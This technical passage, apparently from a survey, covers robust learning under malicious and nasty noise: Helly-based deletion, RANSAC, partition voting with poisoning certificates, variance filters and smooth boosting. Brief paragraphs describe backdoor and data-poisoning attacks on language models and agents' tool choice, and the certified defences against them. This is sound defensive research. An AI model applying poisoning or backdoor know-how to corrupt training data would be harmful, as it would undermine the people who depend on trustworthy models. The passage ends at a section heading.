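The algorithm relies on Helly's theorem, a 1923 result in geometry about convex sets. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. According to the theorem, if a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions has no point in common, then some d + 1 or fewer of those sets have no point in common.

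To apply the theorem, consider halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. A list w of d weights describes each of them, and it labels an input x positive when w·x is above zero. A positive example therefore rules out every w for which w·x is zero or less, and the weights that remain form a convex set. The same holds for negative examples with the sign reversed. If no halfspace fits the whole data set, these convex sets have no point in common, so some group of at most d + 1 examples already contradicts every halfspace. The target fits all the clean examples, so at least one member of the group must be corrupted. (A boundary that need not pass through the origin adds one more number to the description and one more example to the group.)

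Helly's theorem guarantees that such a group exists but gives no way to find it. As the survey *Helly's Theorem* (2015) remarks, checking every group of d + 1 constraints is not efficient. With 1,000 examples and 100 features, there are more than 10^140 groups. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026) uses a much faster procedure for a different problem, in which each constraint is the set of lotteries that one stakeholder would accept. The procedure goes through the constraints one by one and deletes each one if the rest are still contradictory without it. By Helly's theorem, at most d + 1 constraints remain at the end, because any larger contradictory set would still contain a constraint that could be deleted. Each step requires solving one linear program, which computers can do quickly.

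Kannan's algorithm repeats the search until a halfspace fits all the remaining examples, then outputs that halfspace. Each removed group contains at least one corrupted example and at most d clean ones. Suppose a data set has 100,000 examples with 100 features each, and 50 examples are corrupted. The algorithm removes at most 50 groups of 101, which contain at most 5,000 clean examples. The final halfspace fits all the other clean examples, so it is wrong on at most about 5% of the clean data. In general, this bound is about dη, plus a small allowance for sampling error. It stays below ε only if η is below roughly ε/d.

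The same count shows that the algorithm's halfspace has at most d + 1 times as many disagreements as the best halfspace, since even the best one gets at least one example wrong in every group. Substantial improvement would be difficult, because Arora, Babai and colleagues (1993) proved in *Hardness of approximate optima in lattices, codes, and systems in linear equations* that getting within any constant factor of the fewest possible disagreements is NP-hard.

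### When the adversary chooses what to corrupt

Fresh data for every run is hard to get, and a defender usually has one fixed data set. Klivans and colleagues describe sub-sampling as drawing repeated random subsets of that training data. Under malicious noise, using subsets instead of fresh data changes little, because the corrupted examples are selected at random and the clean ones remain a random sample. Nasty noise is harder to defend against, because the adversary sees the whole data set before choosing which examples to replace.

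If the adversary knows how the defender will divide the data, it can spoil every group by placing one bad example in each as soon as η reaches 1/s. With s = 300 and 1% noise, it can place three in each. The defender can prevent this by shuffling the data after the corruption. Blanc and colleagues show that the numbers of corrupted examples in the shuffled groups then behave like independent random counts, as they do under malicious noise, so clean groups appear at the usual rate.

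But these groups are clean only in that they contain no replaced examples. If the adversary has removed every example of one type from the data set, no subset will contain that type. The remaining examples are then no longer a random sample from D, so the learner's guarantee for clean data does not directly apply.

The test also no longer protects the learner, because the adversary knows the test examples when it corrupts the training examples. Blanc and colleagues show this with a class of only two rules, "always positive" and "always negative". Their domain includes special inputs that never occur naturally, each encoding a list of ordinary inputs. Their learner finds the more common label in its sample and usually outputs the rule that always predicts it. But with probability about ε, it outputs a hypothesis that predicts this label only for the inputs on the list in the first special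 example it received, and gets the other ordinary inputs wrong.

The adversary replaces some examples with correctly labelled copies of one special input that lists the whole data set, including the test sample. The bad hypotheses are then right on every test example but wrong on at least 99% of ordinary inputs. All the hypotheses tie for the best test score, and a random choice among them is bad with probability about ε. More runs or a larger test sample do not help, because Blanc and colleagues can build such a case for any number of runs and any test size. Without noise, repetition would make failure very unlikely.

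The example works only if the hypotheses are complex enough to memorise the test sample. If they all come from a class with a small VC dimension, a large enough test sample gives accurate scores for every hypothesis in the class, whichever of them the adversary steers the learner towards. The general guarantee cannot rely on this, because the learner may output any kind of hypothesis.

Blanc and colleagues nevertheless extend Kearns and Li's guarantee to nasty noise, using their theorem that malicious and nasty noise are equivalent for distribution-free learners. The defender collects a much larger data set and runs the entire method, including the test, on a small random part of it. Guy Blanc and Gregory Valiant proved in 2025 that, if this part is small enough, an adversary who sees all the data can do little more damage than one who must corrupt the distribution before the examples are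 drawn. Against this weaker adversary, the examples are independent again, the test is fair, and deletions only change the distribution.

The conversion adds at most η to the error. Since η is already at most a fraction of ε, the defender can run the method with a target of ε/2 and still keep the total error below ε. The tolerated rate of nasty noise is therefore on the order of (ln s)/s or ε, whichever is smaller, as it is for malicious noise.

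The conversion needs an enormous amount of data. If the original method uses n examples in total, the larger data set has to grow with the fourth power of n. In the example with s = 300, n is about 39,000, and its fourth power is about 2 × 10^18. The result shows that nasty noise does not make the problem fundamentally harder for efficient algorithms, but nobody could use the conversion in this form.

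A very small failure probability would require still more data, so Blanc and colleagues repeat the converted learner on several shuffled groups. Their final hypothesis uses the prediction of a randomly chosen trained hypothesis for each new input, rather than the one that performs best in a test, so its error is the average error of the trained hypotheses. The adversary can coordinate its corruption across the groups, but Blanc and colleagues prove that it can hardly ever push this average far above the learner's expected error. Averaging works only because the converted learner already has a low expected error. It could not replace the test in Kearns and Li's method, where 97.5% of the runs in the example have no guarantee.

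For halfspaces, Kannan's method avoids these complications because it needs neither a clean subset nor a separate test. Each group it removes contains at least one corrupted example, even when the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt. The final halfspace can disagree with the original clean data only on examples that were in those groups or that the adversary replaced. Together, these make up at most about a (d + 1)η fraction of the data, so the method also tolerates nasty noise at a rate of order ε/d.

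## RANSAC and voting over subsets

Repeated sub-sampling takes much less computation when a few points are enough to fit a model. RANSAC, short for random sample consensus, is the best-known method of this kind. *Random Sample Consensus* (Fischler and Bolles, 1981) introduced it to work out where a camera stood from the landmarks in its picture. The landmark-finding software sometimes picked out the wrong object, and errors that large do not average out. The method has five steps.

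1. Draw at random the smallest number of points that determines a model, such as two for a line or three for a circle.
2. Fit the model to those points.
3. Count how many points in the whole data set lie within a set tolerance of the model. These points are its consensus set.
4. Repeat with new random subsets until a consensus set is large enough or the trials run out, and keep the model with the largest one.
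5. Refit that model to its whole consensus set, for instance by least squares.

Fischler and Bolles illustrate the method with seven points: (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (10, 2). The last is a gross error, which they call a "poisoned point". One common remedy was to fit a line to all the points by least squares, delete the point furthest from it, and repeat. Here that procedure deletes three good points and keeps the bad one. RANSAC instead fits a line to a pair of points, and there are 21 possible pairs. Ten of them give the line y = x, which passes within the tolerance of 0.8 of all six good points. A line through the bad point and any other point fits at most three points.

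A wrong model can also gain support by chance. If each point has less than an even chance of fitting a given wrong model, the probability that five further points all fit it is less than 1/32. Fischler and Bolles therefore consider five points beyond the original subset enough for 95% confidence. This reasoning suits a landmark detector whose mistakes are independent. But a poisoner could place all its points on one false line, and RANSAC would then find the true line only if more points fit it than fit the false one.

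### The number of trials

Suppose a share w of the points is clean. A random subset of s points is entirely clean with probability of about w^s, so N subsets all contain an outlier with probability (1 − w^s)^N. To find at least one clean subset with probability p, the number of trials must be at least

N = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − w^s).

With 30% outliers, a random pair of points is clean with probability 0.7² = 0.49, and seven trials give a 99% chance of drawing at least one clean pair because 0.51^7 is just under 1%. A subset of eight is clean 5.8% of the time, and reaching the same 99% takes 78 trials. The first three rows below come from Collins's table in *Least Squares and RANSAC for Parameter Estimation*, and the last applies the same formula to subsets of 100.

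| Points per subset | 5% outliers | 30% outliers | 50% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 17 |
| 4 | 3 | 17 | 72 |
| 8 | 5 | 78 | 1,177 |
| 100 | 776 | 1.4 × 10^16 | 5.8 × 10^30 |

At 30% outliers, each extra point in the subset multiplies the number of trials by about 1.4. A computer that fitted and tested a million models per second would need about 450 years to run the trials for subsets of 100 points. At 5% outliers, subsets of 100 are manageable, but subsets of 1,000 are not.

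The formula treats the draws as independent, although each clean point drawn leaves fewer clean points for the next draw. *Fixing the RANSAC Stopping Criterion* (Schönberger, Larsson and Pollefeys, 2025) found this approximation in the vast majority of RANSAC software. It makes little difference in a large data set. With 20 points, half of them outliers, and subsets of five, the usual formula gives 146 trials for 99% confidence, but the exact calculation gives 282, and stopping at 146 succeeds only about 91% of the time. In one of the paper's experiments, fitting ellipses to 100 points with 20 clean, the exact rule ran 49% more trials and improved the accuracy score by 4% to 6%.

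### Why RANSAC suits geometry

Many computer vision problems have only a few unknowns, so each subset can be small. Schönberger and colleagues list subsets of three points for finding a camera's position, four for the mapping between two views of a flat surface, and five or seven for the relative position of two cameras. Clean points also fit the right model to within a small measurement error, so the count in step 3 sharply separates good models from bad ones.

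Neither condition holds for a model with many parameters. A linear regression with 100 coefficients needs at least 100 points, and no small subset of the data determines the millions of weights in a neural network. Even a clean minimal subset would be of little use, because a regression with 100 coefficients fits 100 points exactly, including their noise. It may predict the other clean points so badly that few of them fall within its consensus set. Using more points per subset would reduce this problem but make clean subsets even rarer.

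### Voting instead of selecting

RANSAC and Kearns and Li's method both train many models and keep one. A defender can instead keep them all and let them vote on each new input, without having to work out which subsets were clean. Levine and Feizi (2020) used this idea in *Deep Partition Aggregation* to derive a guarantee for individual predictions.

Levine and Feizi's method splits the training set into k partitions that do not overlap, and trains one model on each. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example into a number, assigns each example to a partition. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder. The rule depends only on the example, so inserting or deleting one example cannot move any other to a new partition. They also sort the examples in each partition and fix the random seed, so that an unchanged partition always produces the same model.

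One inserted or deleted example changes one partition, one model and at most one vote. Suppose 35 of 50 models vote "cat" for an image and 15 vote "dog". Each vote that an attacker moves from "cat" to "dog" reduces the margin of 20 by two. Nine changes leave "cat" ahead by 26 to 24, while ten produce a tie. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class that comes first in a fixed numbering. The prediction is certain to survive ten insertions or deletions if "cat" comes first, and nine if "dog" does.

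If the winning class has n₁ votes and another class has n₂, the certificate against that class is (n₁ − n₂)/2 rounded down, or (n₁ − n₂ − 1)/2 rounded down if that class wins ties. The overall certificate is the smallest of these values across all the other classes. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different partition, so a certificate of ten insertions or deletions covers five alterations.

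The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the hash function, puts one bad example in each of the partitions that matter most, and fully controls each affected model with that one example. It also holds if the training set is already poisoned when the defender counts the votes. If the set contains ten inserted examples, a certificate of ten means that the prediction would be the same without them, though the prediction may still be wrong.

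The guarantee applies to each input separately, so it also covers attacks on chosen inputs, where a bound on average error helps little. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) extends the guarantee to backdoors, provided that models trained on clean data still classify inputs containing the trigger correctly.

### Certified results

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The median certificate below is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of all test images are still correctly classified and certified.

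| Data set and training examples | Partitions | Clean accuracy | Median certificate | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 | 0.75% |
| MNIST, 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 | 0.85% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 | 0.010% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.52% | none | none |
| GTSRB, 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 | 0.051% |
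| GTSRB, 39,209 | 100 | 55.90% | 4 | 0.010% |

With 3,000 partitions, each digit model is trained on about 20 examples and is right only half the time, yet the vote is right 93% of the time. Photographs are much harder to learn from so few examples. Ordinary networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 exceed 90% accuracy, and using even 50 partitions lowers accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The largest possible certificate with k partitions is k/2, so it rises as partitions are added, but on CIFAR-10 the extra partitions weaken the models so much that the median certificate falls.

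The results are far better if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn features from all the inputs without their labels, and needs its own partition only to match those features to labels. With 1,000 partitions on CIFAR-10, this version reaches 89.02% clean accuracy and a median certificate of 392 flipped labels, or 0.78% of the data.

*Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) gives a similar guarantee for bagging, an older method that trains each model on s examples drawn at random with replacement from all n. If an attacker alters r examples, a subset contains none of them with probability (1 − r/n)^s. In the worst case, every subset that does contain one switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between their vote shares by 2(1 − (1 − r/n)^s). The prediction is safe if this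 reduction is smaller than the original gap. For MNIST with s = 100, even a unanimous vote is safe against at most 414 altered examples.

Training a model on every possible subset is infeasible, so Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models and estimated the vote shares from them. Their certificates therefore hold with 99.9% confidence, whereas those of Levine and Feizi are certain. On MNIST with s = 100, their method correctly classified 91.1% of test images and certified them against an attacker who altered, inserted or deleted 100 training examples. Larger subsets raised accuracy on clean data but made certified accuracy fall faster as the number of poisoned examples grew. Jia and colleagues also proved that no larger certificate is possible without assumptions about how the models learn.

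Later work refined both schemes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by reusing each example in several models on a fixed plan. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many predictions an attacker can change at once. The certified accuracies above are more pessimistic because they are calculated as if the attacker could choose a different set of poisoned examples for each test image.

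### Certificates in 2026

All of these certificates assume that one bad example can change a model's vote, which is often far from true. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many flipped labels each model can withstand, then find the fewest flips an attacker needs to change the ensemble's result. Suppose ten models split 7 to 3 and changing the result takes three votes. The ordinary certificate covers two flips. If changing each model's vote takes 20 flips, the attacker needs 60, and the certificate covers 59.

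For one type of model on CIFAR-10, this gave a median certificate of 219 flips with 10 partitions and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it gave 356 flips with 12 partitions and only 82 with 1,200. These results are evidence against the belief that strong certificates require many partitions, although 219 is below the 392 that Levine and Feizi certified with 1,000 partitions and a different classifier. A single model trained on all of CIFAR-10 kept some certified accuracy at up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the data, while Levine and Feizi's method certified nothing beyond 500. The new calculations cover only label flips and are exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, whose training is mathematically simpler than that of real ones.

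In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) brought partition voting to language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each model votes on the next token. Changing one token affects all the later ones, and many changes are harmless, so they also certify that an attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Producing a particular output is usually harder than just changing the output. If 50 models give 25 votes to one token, 20 to another and 5 to a harmful one, an attacker can change the winner by changing three votes, but must change 13 to put the harmful token in first place without a tie.

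Voting has been used to certify an agent's choice of software tools against changes to up to 0.5% of the training data. In tests with real backdoor attacks, it cut the attackers' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The certificates cover only the data for later training stages such as fine-tuning. Voting also takes a lot of compute, because every model in the vote has to process every token.

Small data sets can be split into only a few partitions. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies the method to networks of linked items in which an attacker can change both labels and links. Labels and links are so sparse there that the defender can use only about ten partitions, and the vote then gives hardly any usable certificate against even one poisoned label or link.

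### What selection and voting can tolerate

Selection needs only one clean subset, while voting needs more than half of the models to be trained on clean subsets. If examples are corrupted at random and each model uses s of them, voting meets this condition only when the noise rate is below about 0.69/s. Kearns and Li's selection method works up to a noise rate of about (ln s)/s. For s = 300, the limits are about 0.23% for voting and 1.9% for selection.

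Voting gives a stronger kind of guarantee in return. Selection uses a test sample to find a model whose average error is probably low. A partition vote guarantees, for each input, that a definite number of poisoned examples cannot change the prediction, although that number may be zero. It needs no test sample and makes no assumption about the distribution of the data.

Selection can require thousands of training runs but produces a single model for making predictions. Partition voting uses each example to train only one model, and training all 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor. However, every prediction requires running all 50 models.

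If the number of models k stays fixed, a certificate of k/2 examples also covers a smaller share of the data as the data set grows. With 50 models the limit is 25 examples, which is 0.05% of a data set of 50,000 and 0.00005% of one of 50 million. An attacker who supplies a constant share of the data, for instance through web pages that a developer collects, soon exceeds this limit. The defender can add partitions as the data set grows, but each model needs enough examples to learn the task. With s examples per partition, the limit is 1/(2s) of the data, so withstanding 1% of inserted or deleted examples requires partitions of at most 50 examples.

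*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task requires at least s clean examples, no method can tolerate a poisoned share of the training data much larger than order 1/s. If the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so large improvements have to come from learners that need fewer examples. Jia and colleagues raised their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 considerably by starting from a network already trained on other images, but they had to assume that nobody had poisoned that network.

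## Removing outliers by variance when learning halfspaces

For halfspaces, sub-sampling and Kannan's method both tolerate a noise rate of only order ε/d, where d is the number of features, so doubling d halves the tolerable rate. In 2009, Klivans and colleagues removed most of this dependence on d for data from certain well-behaved distributions. Their algorithm deletes points that together give the data too much variance in one direction, then trains on the remaining points, even if some of them are corrupted.

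### The averaging algorithm

In the simplest setting, the clean inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions and the boundary passes through the origin. The target is a unit vector u, and the label of a point x is the sign of u·x, either +1 or −1. The averaging algorithm multiplies each training point by its label, takes the mean v of the results, and labels a new point x by the sign of v·x.

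Multiplying by the label moves every negative point to the opposite side of the sphere, so all the clean points end up on the same side of the boundary as u. Their components in other directions cancel, so their mean lies along u. On the sphere, the error of a halfspace is the angle between its direction and u, divided by 180°, so an angle of 18° means an error of 10%.

However, the clean mean is short, because in high dimensions nearly all points on the sphere are almost perpendicular to any given direction, with a typical projection of 1/√d. The mean's length is about 0.8/√d, or 0.025 for 1,000 features. The defender can discard any point off the sphere, so a corrupted point cannot be longer than a clean one, but corrupted points need not cancel each other out.

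Suppose the adversary controls 1% of the examples and places them all at one point perpendicular to u, with the same label. These examples add 0.01 to the mean at a right angle to the clean 0.025, which turns the classifier by 22° and gives it an error of 12%. With slightly more than 2.5% of the examples, the adversary can reverse the classifier by pulling directly against u. *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* (Kalai, Klivans and colleagues, 2006) proves that averaging tolerates malicious noise of order ε/√d, which is about 0.8% for 1,000 features and a target error of 10%.

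They also found that averaging is much more accurate when the adversary can change only labels. Its error is then at most of order η√log(1/η), plus a small sampling error, regardless of the number of features. The inputs remain uniform, so few of them project far in any one direction, which limits how much the changed labels can shift the average. Malicious noise does more harm because the adversary can place its points where they shift the average most.

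One remedy from Kalai and colleagues uses the fact that random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly perpendicular, so almost every pair is about √2 apart. Their algorithm removes any pair that is noticeably closer. This catches points stacked in one place, but the adversary can give its points a smaller shared component. The squared length of a mean is the average inner product over all pairs of points. The test limits each inner product to about √(log m/d) for m examples, so the corrupted points' mean can still have a length of about (log m/d)^(1/4). The tolerated rate rises to order ε/(d log(d/ε))^(1/4).

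### The variance filter

A component shared by many points can be too small to notice in any pair of them but still show up in the data as a whole. Suppose d is 1,000 and 1% of the points have a projection of 0.3 onto the same direction. Two of these points have an inner product of about 0.09, and about one clean pair in 500 exceeds that by chance. But the 1% together nearly double the average squared projection in that direction, from 0.001 to 0.0019. Klivans and colleagues' algorithm tests for this kind of excess.

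1. Draw m examples, where m is a suitably large polynomial in d/ε.
2. Find the unit vector w for which the sum of (w·x)² over the remaining examples is largest. If the sum is below 10m log m/d, go to step 4.
3. Delete every example for which (w·x)² is at least 10 log m/d, and return to step 2.
4. Run the averaging algorithm on the remaining examples.

The logarithms are natural. Step 2 is principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. The best w is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue of the sum of xxᵀ over the examples, and a computer can find it quickly.

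The filter ignores labels, so it keeps ordinary points with wrong labels. Averaging can tolerate these points because they do no more harm than label noise. Klivans and colleagues note that earlier outlier-removal methods do not seem to help here, because they define outliers so strictly that no point on the sphere can qualify once a significant share of the data is uniform.

### What each round removes

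The squared projections of a point onto d perpendicular directions add up to 1, so the clean points' squared projections average 1/d in every direction. With on the order of d³ examples, up to logarithmic factors, the clean points' squared projections sum to at most 2m/d in all directions at once. The bound has to cover all directions because the algorithm chooses w after seeing the data, including the corrupted part. Deleting points cannot increase the sum, so the bound holds in every round.

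If step 3 runs, the total in direction w is at least 10m log m/d. The clean points contribute at most 2m/d, so the corrupted ones contribute more than 9m log m/d. Each corrupted point below the cut contributes less than 10 log m/d, and at most half of the sample is corrupted, so these points contribute at most 5m log m/d in total. The remaining 4m log m/d must come from corrupted points beyond the cut. Each of those contributes at most 1, because it has unit length, so the round deletes at least 4m log m/d corrupted points.

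Klivans and colleagues prove that at most 6d log m clean points lie beyond the cut in any direction. If the direction is fixed before the sample is drawn, there are almost certainly none, because a clean point's squared projection exceeds 10 log m/d with probability at most 1/m⁵. The larger bound is needed because a direction chosen after the sample is drawn could point straight at a clean example.

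The sample has at most m/2 corrupted points to remove, so the algorithm runs for at most d/(8 log m) rounds. Together, these rounds delete fewer than d² clean points, which is a tiny share of the sample when m is much larger than d².

### Why the remaining points do little harm

The filter stops once no direction has a large sum of squared projections, and some corrupted points may remain. But *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* explains that outliers cannot move a mean far without raising the variance. If a share η of the points moves the mean by δ in some direction, their projections onto that direction must average δ/η, so they add at least δ²/η to the average squared projection.

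The filter keeps that average below about 10(log m)/d, so δ is at most about √(10η(log m)/d). The clean mean has length about 0.8/√d. Both lengths scale as 1/√d, so their ratio depends on d only through the logarithm. The angle between v and u, and therefore the error, is of order √(η log m). The deleted clean points and sampling variation add two more terms, which are negligible when m is large enough. Since m is polynomial in d/ε, the algorithm reaches a target error of ε at noise rates of order ε²/log(d/ε).

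### Testing the constants

The theorem describes what happens as d grows, and its constants make the filter almost useless at ordinary sizes. With 1,000 features and a billion examples, log m is 20.7 and the cut falls at a projection of 0.46, more than 14 times the typical 0.03. By the lemmas, each round would delete at least 83 million corrupted points and at most 124,000 clean ones. But step 3 runs only if about a fifth of the sample is corrupted, because the stopping level is 0.207m and each point adds at most 1 to the sum. An adversary who corrupts slightly more than 2.5% of the sample can already reverse the classifier.

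With 100 features and a million examples, the cut for the squared projection is 1.38, which no point on the unit sphere can reach, so the filter never removes anything. More generally, the filter can act only if d exceeds 10 log m. If m is d³, catching the attack that places 1% of the examples at one point requires about 31,000 features and therefore about 3 × 10^13 examples.

The error guarantee is equally loose. With a billion examples, the proof guarantees an error of 10% only for noise rates up to about 0.01%, although plain averaging withstands a noise rate of about 0.8% with 1,000 features.

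A defender could tighten the filter so that it stops only when the sum falls below 2m/d, twice the clean level, and lower the cut to match. With 1,000 features, the stacked 1% raises the sum to about 0.011m, more than five times the new stopping level. An adversary who knows that level can reduce the shared projection of the malicious points to 0.32, which keeps the sum just below it. The points' pull on the mean then falls from 0.01 to 0.0032, and the classifier's error falls from 12% to 4%. With more features the error would stay at 4%, whereas without a filter it would keep rising.

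### Isotropic log-concave data

Real data are rarely uniform on a sphere, and Klivans and colleagues extended their result to isotropic log-concave distributions, whose densities have a concave logarithm. A distribution is isotropic if its mean is zero and its variance is 1 in every direction. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Shen, 2021) lists Gaussian, exponential and logistic distributions among the examples. Uniform distributions over convex shapes also qualify after suitable shifting and rescaling. A defender who does not know the right rescaling would have to estimate it from partly corrupted data.

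The proof uses two properties of these distributions. Their tails are light, so few clean points lie far out in any direction. They are also anti-concentrated, meaning that the chance that a point's projection falls in an interval is at most the interval's length. Few clean points can therefore lie very close to the boundary.

Averaging alone is not accurate for such data, even without noise. Suppose the points have two features and are uniformly distributed on a square, and u is 22.5° from one of the axes. The mean of label times point is only 16.3° from that axis, so the resulting classifier mislabels 3% of clean points however much data is used. This classifier is still better than guessing, and boosting can build an accurate classifier from many hypotheses that are only slightly better than guessing.

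### Smooth boosting

A boosting algorithm runs such a weak learner in rounds. In each round it gives more weight to the examples that earlier hypotheses got wrong, and at the end it combines all the hypotheses in a vote. Corrupted examples are a particular danger because good hypotheses keep getting them wrong, so their weight keeps growing. AdaBoost, a widely used boosting algorithm, guarantees no useful limit on this growth.

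*Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise* (Servedio, 2003) gives an example in which 1% of the m training examples are corrupted and the weak learner tolerates 10%. If the booster gives some examples a weight of 20/m, twenty times an equal share, the corrupted ones could make up 20% of the total weight, but capping every weight at 10/m keeps them to at most 10%.

Servedio's algorithm, SmoothBoost, enforces such a cap. Every example starts with weight 1. After each round, the algorithm adds up how far the hypotheses so far agree with the example's label and subtracts a small required margin for each round. If this total N is negative, the weight is 1. Otherwise it is (1 − γ)^(N/2), where γ is the weak learner's advantage over random guessing. The algorithm divides the weights by their sum before passing them to the weak learner, and stops when the average weight falls below κ, the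 target error on the training set.

Until then the weights add up to at least κm, and none exceeds 1, so no example has more than 1/(κm) of the total weight. A noise rate of η can therefore rise to at most η/κ. Any example that the final vote gets wrong still has a weight of 1, so the vote is wrong on less than a fraction κ of the sample. SmoothBoost needs fewer than 2/(κγ²√(1 − γ)) rounds, while AdaBoost's number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/κ.

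Servedio also showed that the cap is the best possible up to a constant factor. If a booster could guarantee a cap 64 times lower, a learner could use it to reach an error of ε at a malicious noise rate of 2ε, which is above Kearns and Li's ceiling. The proof uses two rules and four inputs, like the "winner" and "prize" rules in the spam example.

Servedio had used averaging as the weak learner without removing outliers. His method tolerates a noise rate of order ε times the margin, which is the smallest distance between a clean point and the boundary when all points have length at most 1. This rate is low when the margin is small, as it usually is in high dimensions.

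### Combining the filter with boosting

Klivans and colleagues put the variance filter inside the weak learner. In each boosting round, their algorithm draws examples according to the current weights and discards any that are implausibly long. It then applies the filter, with a stopping level of order m log²(d/ε) and a cut at a projection of order log(d/ε), and averages label times point over the remaining examples to get a vector v. The hypothesis is a scaled version of v·x, so it gives a degree of confidence as well as a label.

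Boosting can multiply the noise rate in this step by up to 1/ε. It can also concentrate weight on clean points near the boundary, which contribute little to the mean. Anti-concentration limits this second effect, because under the original distribution a point lies within ε/4 of the boundary with probability at most ε/2. Reweighting raises this probability to at most one half, so at least half of the clean weight is more than ε/4 from the boundary, and the clean mean has length at least ε/8.

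The corrupted points that survive the filter can move the mean by about log(d/ε)·√(η/ε). This shift must be smaller than a constant times ε for the clean points to dominate, so the algorithm tolerates a noise rate η of order ε³/log²(d/ε). Klivans and colleagues knew of no earlier polynomial-time algorithm for isotropic log-concave data with malicious noise.

The running time is polynomial but far from practical. The weak learner's advantage over guessing is of order ε²/(d log(d/ε)). With 1,000 features and a target error of 10%, this is about one in a million if the hidden constant is 1, and SmoothBoost's upper bound on the number of rounds is then about 10^13.

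The table compares the tolerated rates. The last two columns are for a target error of 10% with every hidden constant set to 1, so they show only how the rates change with d.

| Method | Clean data | Order of tolerated rate | d = 1,000 | d = 10^9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sub-sampling | Any distribution | ε/d | 0.01% | 0.00000001% |
| Averaging | Uniform on the sphere | ε/√d | 0.32% | 0.00032% |
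| Removing close pairs, then averaging | Uniform on the sphere | ε/(d log(d/ε))^(1/4) | 1.0% | 0.026% |
| Variance filter, then averaging | Uniform on the sphere | ε²/log(d/ε) | 0.11% | 0.043% |
| Variance filter with smooth boosting | Isotropic log-concave | ε³/log²(d/ε) | 0.0012% | 0.00019% |

The rate of malicious data that the variance filter tolerates hardly falls as d grows, but it shrinks with the square or cube of ε. On these figures, the filter tolerates more than the removal of close pairs does only above about 90 million features. Shen recounts that later work raised the tolerated rate to order ε for log-concave data by giving suspicious points less weight instead of deleting them.

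When the adversary can change only labels, Klivans and colleagues drop the variance filter and keep the boosting. Their algorithm then tolerates a noise rate of order ε³/log(1/ε), which does not depend on d.

### Other data and other classifiers

The filter depends on knowing how much clean data should vary. If clean data vary much more in one direction than in others, a filter designed for equal variance will delete clean points in that direction. Later methods adapt the filter to other distributions and classifiers, and some apply it to gradients instead of inputs.

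*The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) replaced squared projections with low-degree polynomials. The filter looks for a polynomial whose average over the data is much larger than the clean distribution allows, and removes the points where that polynomial is largest. The learner then fits a polynomial to the labels of the remaining points. Without the filter, a single point far from the origin could ruin this fit, because polynomials grow without limit. The method works for any class of rules that low-degree polynomials approximate well, and its error is at most 2η + ε under nasty noise.

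*Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to η + ε, the optimum that Blanc had found for randomised hypotheses when the distribution is known. Its algorithm builds the hypothesis over many rounds and runs a new filter in each one. The paper also settled Blanc's open question by reaching this error efficiently with only a subroutine for empirical risk minimisation. Without such a subroutine, learning a halfspace from Gaussian data takes about d^(1/ε²) time, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, which is about 100 for a target excess error of 10%. The 2009 algorithms tolerate less noise, but their running time is polynomial in both 1/ε and d.

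Yes-or-no features are harder because anti-concentration fails. Suppose each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the target depends on the sum of the first two. That sum is zero half the time, so half of the points lie exactly on the boundary. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first algorithm for such data whose running time is polynomial in both d and 1/ε. The algorithm first identifies the most influential features and learns their weights separately. When only labels are wrong, its error is of order η^(1/25), so even with a hidden constant of 1, an error of 10% would require a noise rate of 10^(−25).

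In 2009, Klivans and colleagues knew of no method for arbitrary distributions that was better than Kearns and Li's general one, and said that even a small improvement would be very interesting. The later filters also assume something about the clean data, because the problem for arbitrary distributions appears to be computationally hard.

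## Down-weighting outliers near the decision boundary

The variance filter tolerates noise of order ε² or ε³, which is far below the ceiling of ε/(1 + ε) when the target error ε is small. *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for isotropic log-concave data that tolerates malicious noise at any rate below Cε, where the constant C does not depend on the number of features. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because a slight variant of Kearns and Li's construction gives the same ceiling even for data that are uniform on the sphere.

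The algorithm improves a classifier in phases. In each phase, it uses only the points near the current boundary, gives suspicious points less weight, and searches for a better classifier close to the current one.

### Why minimising a convex loss is not enough

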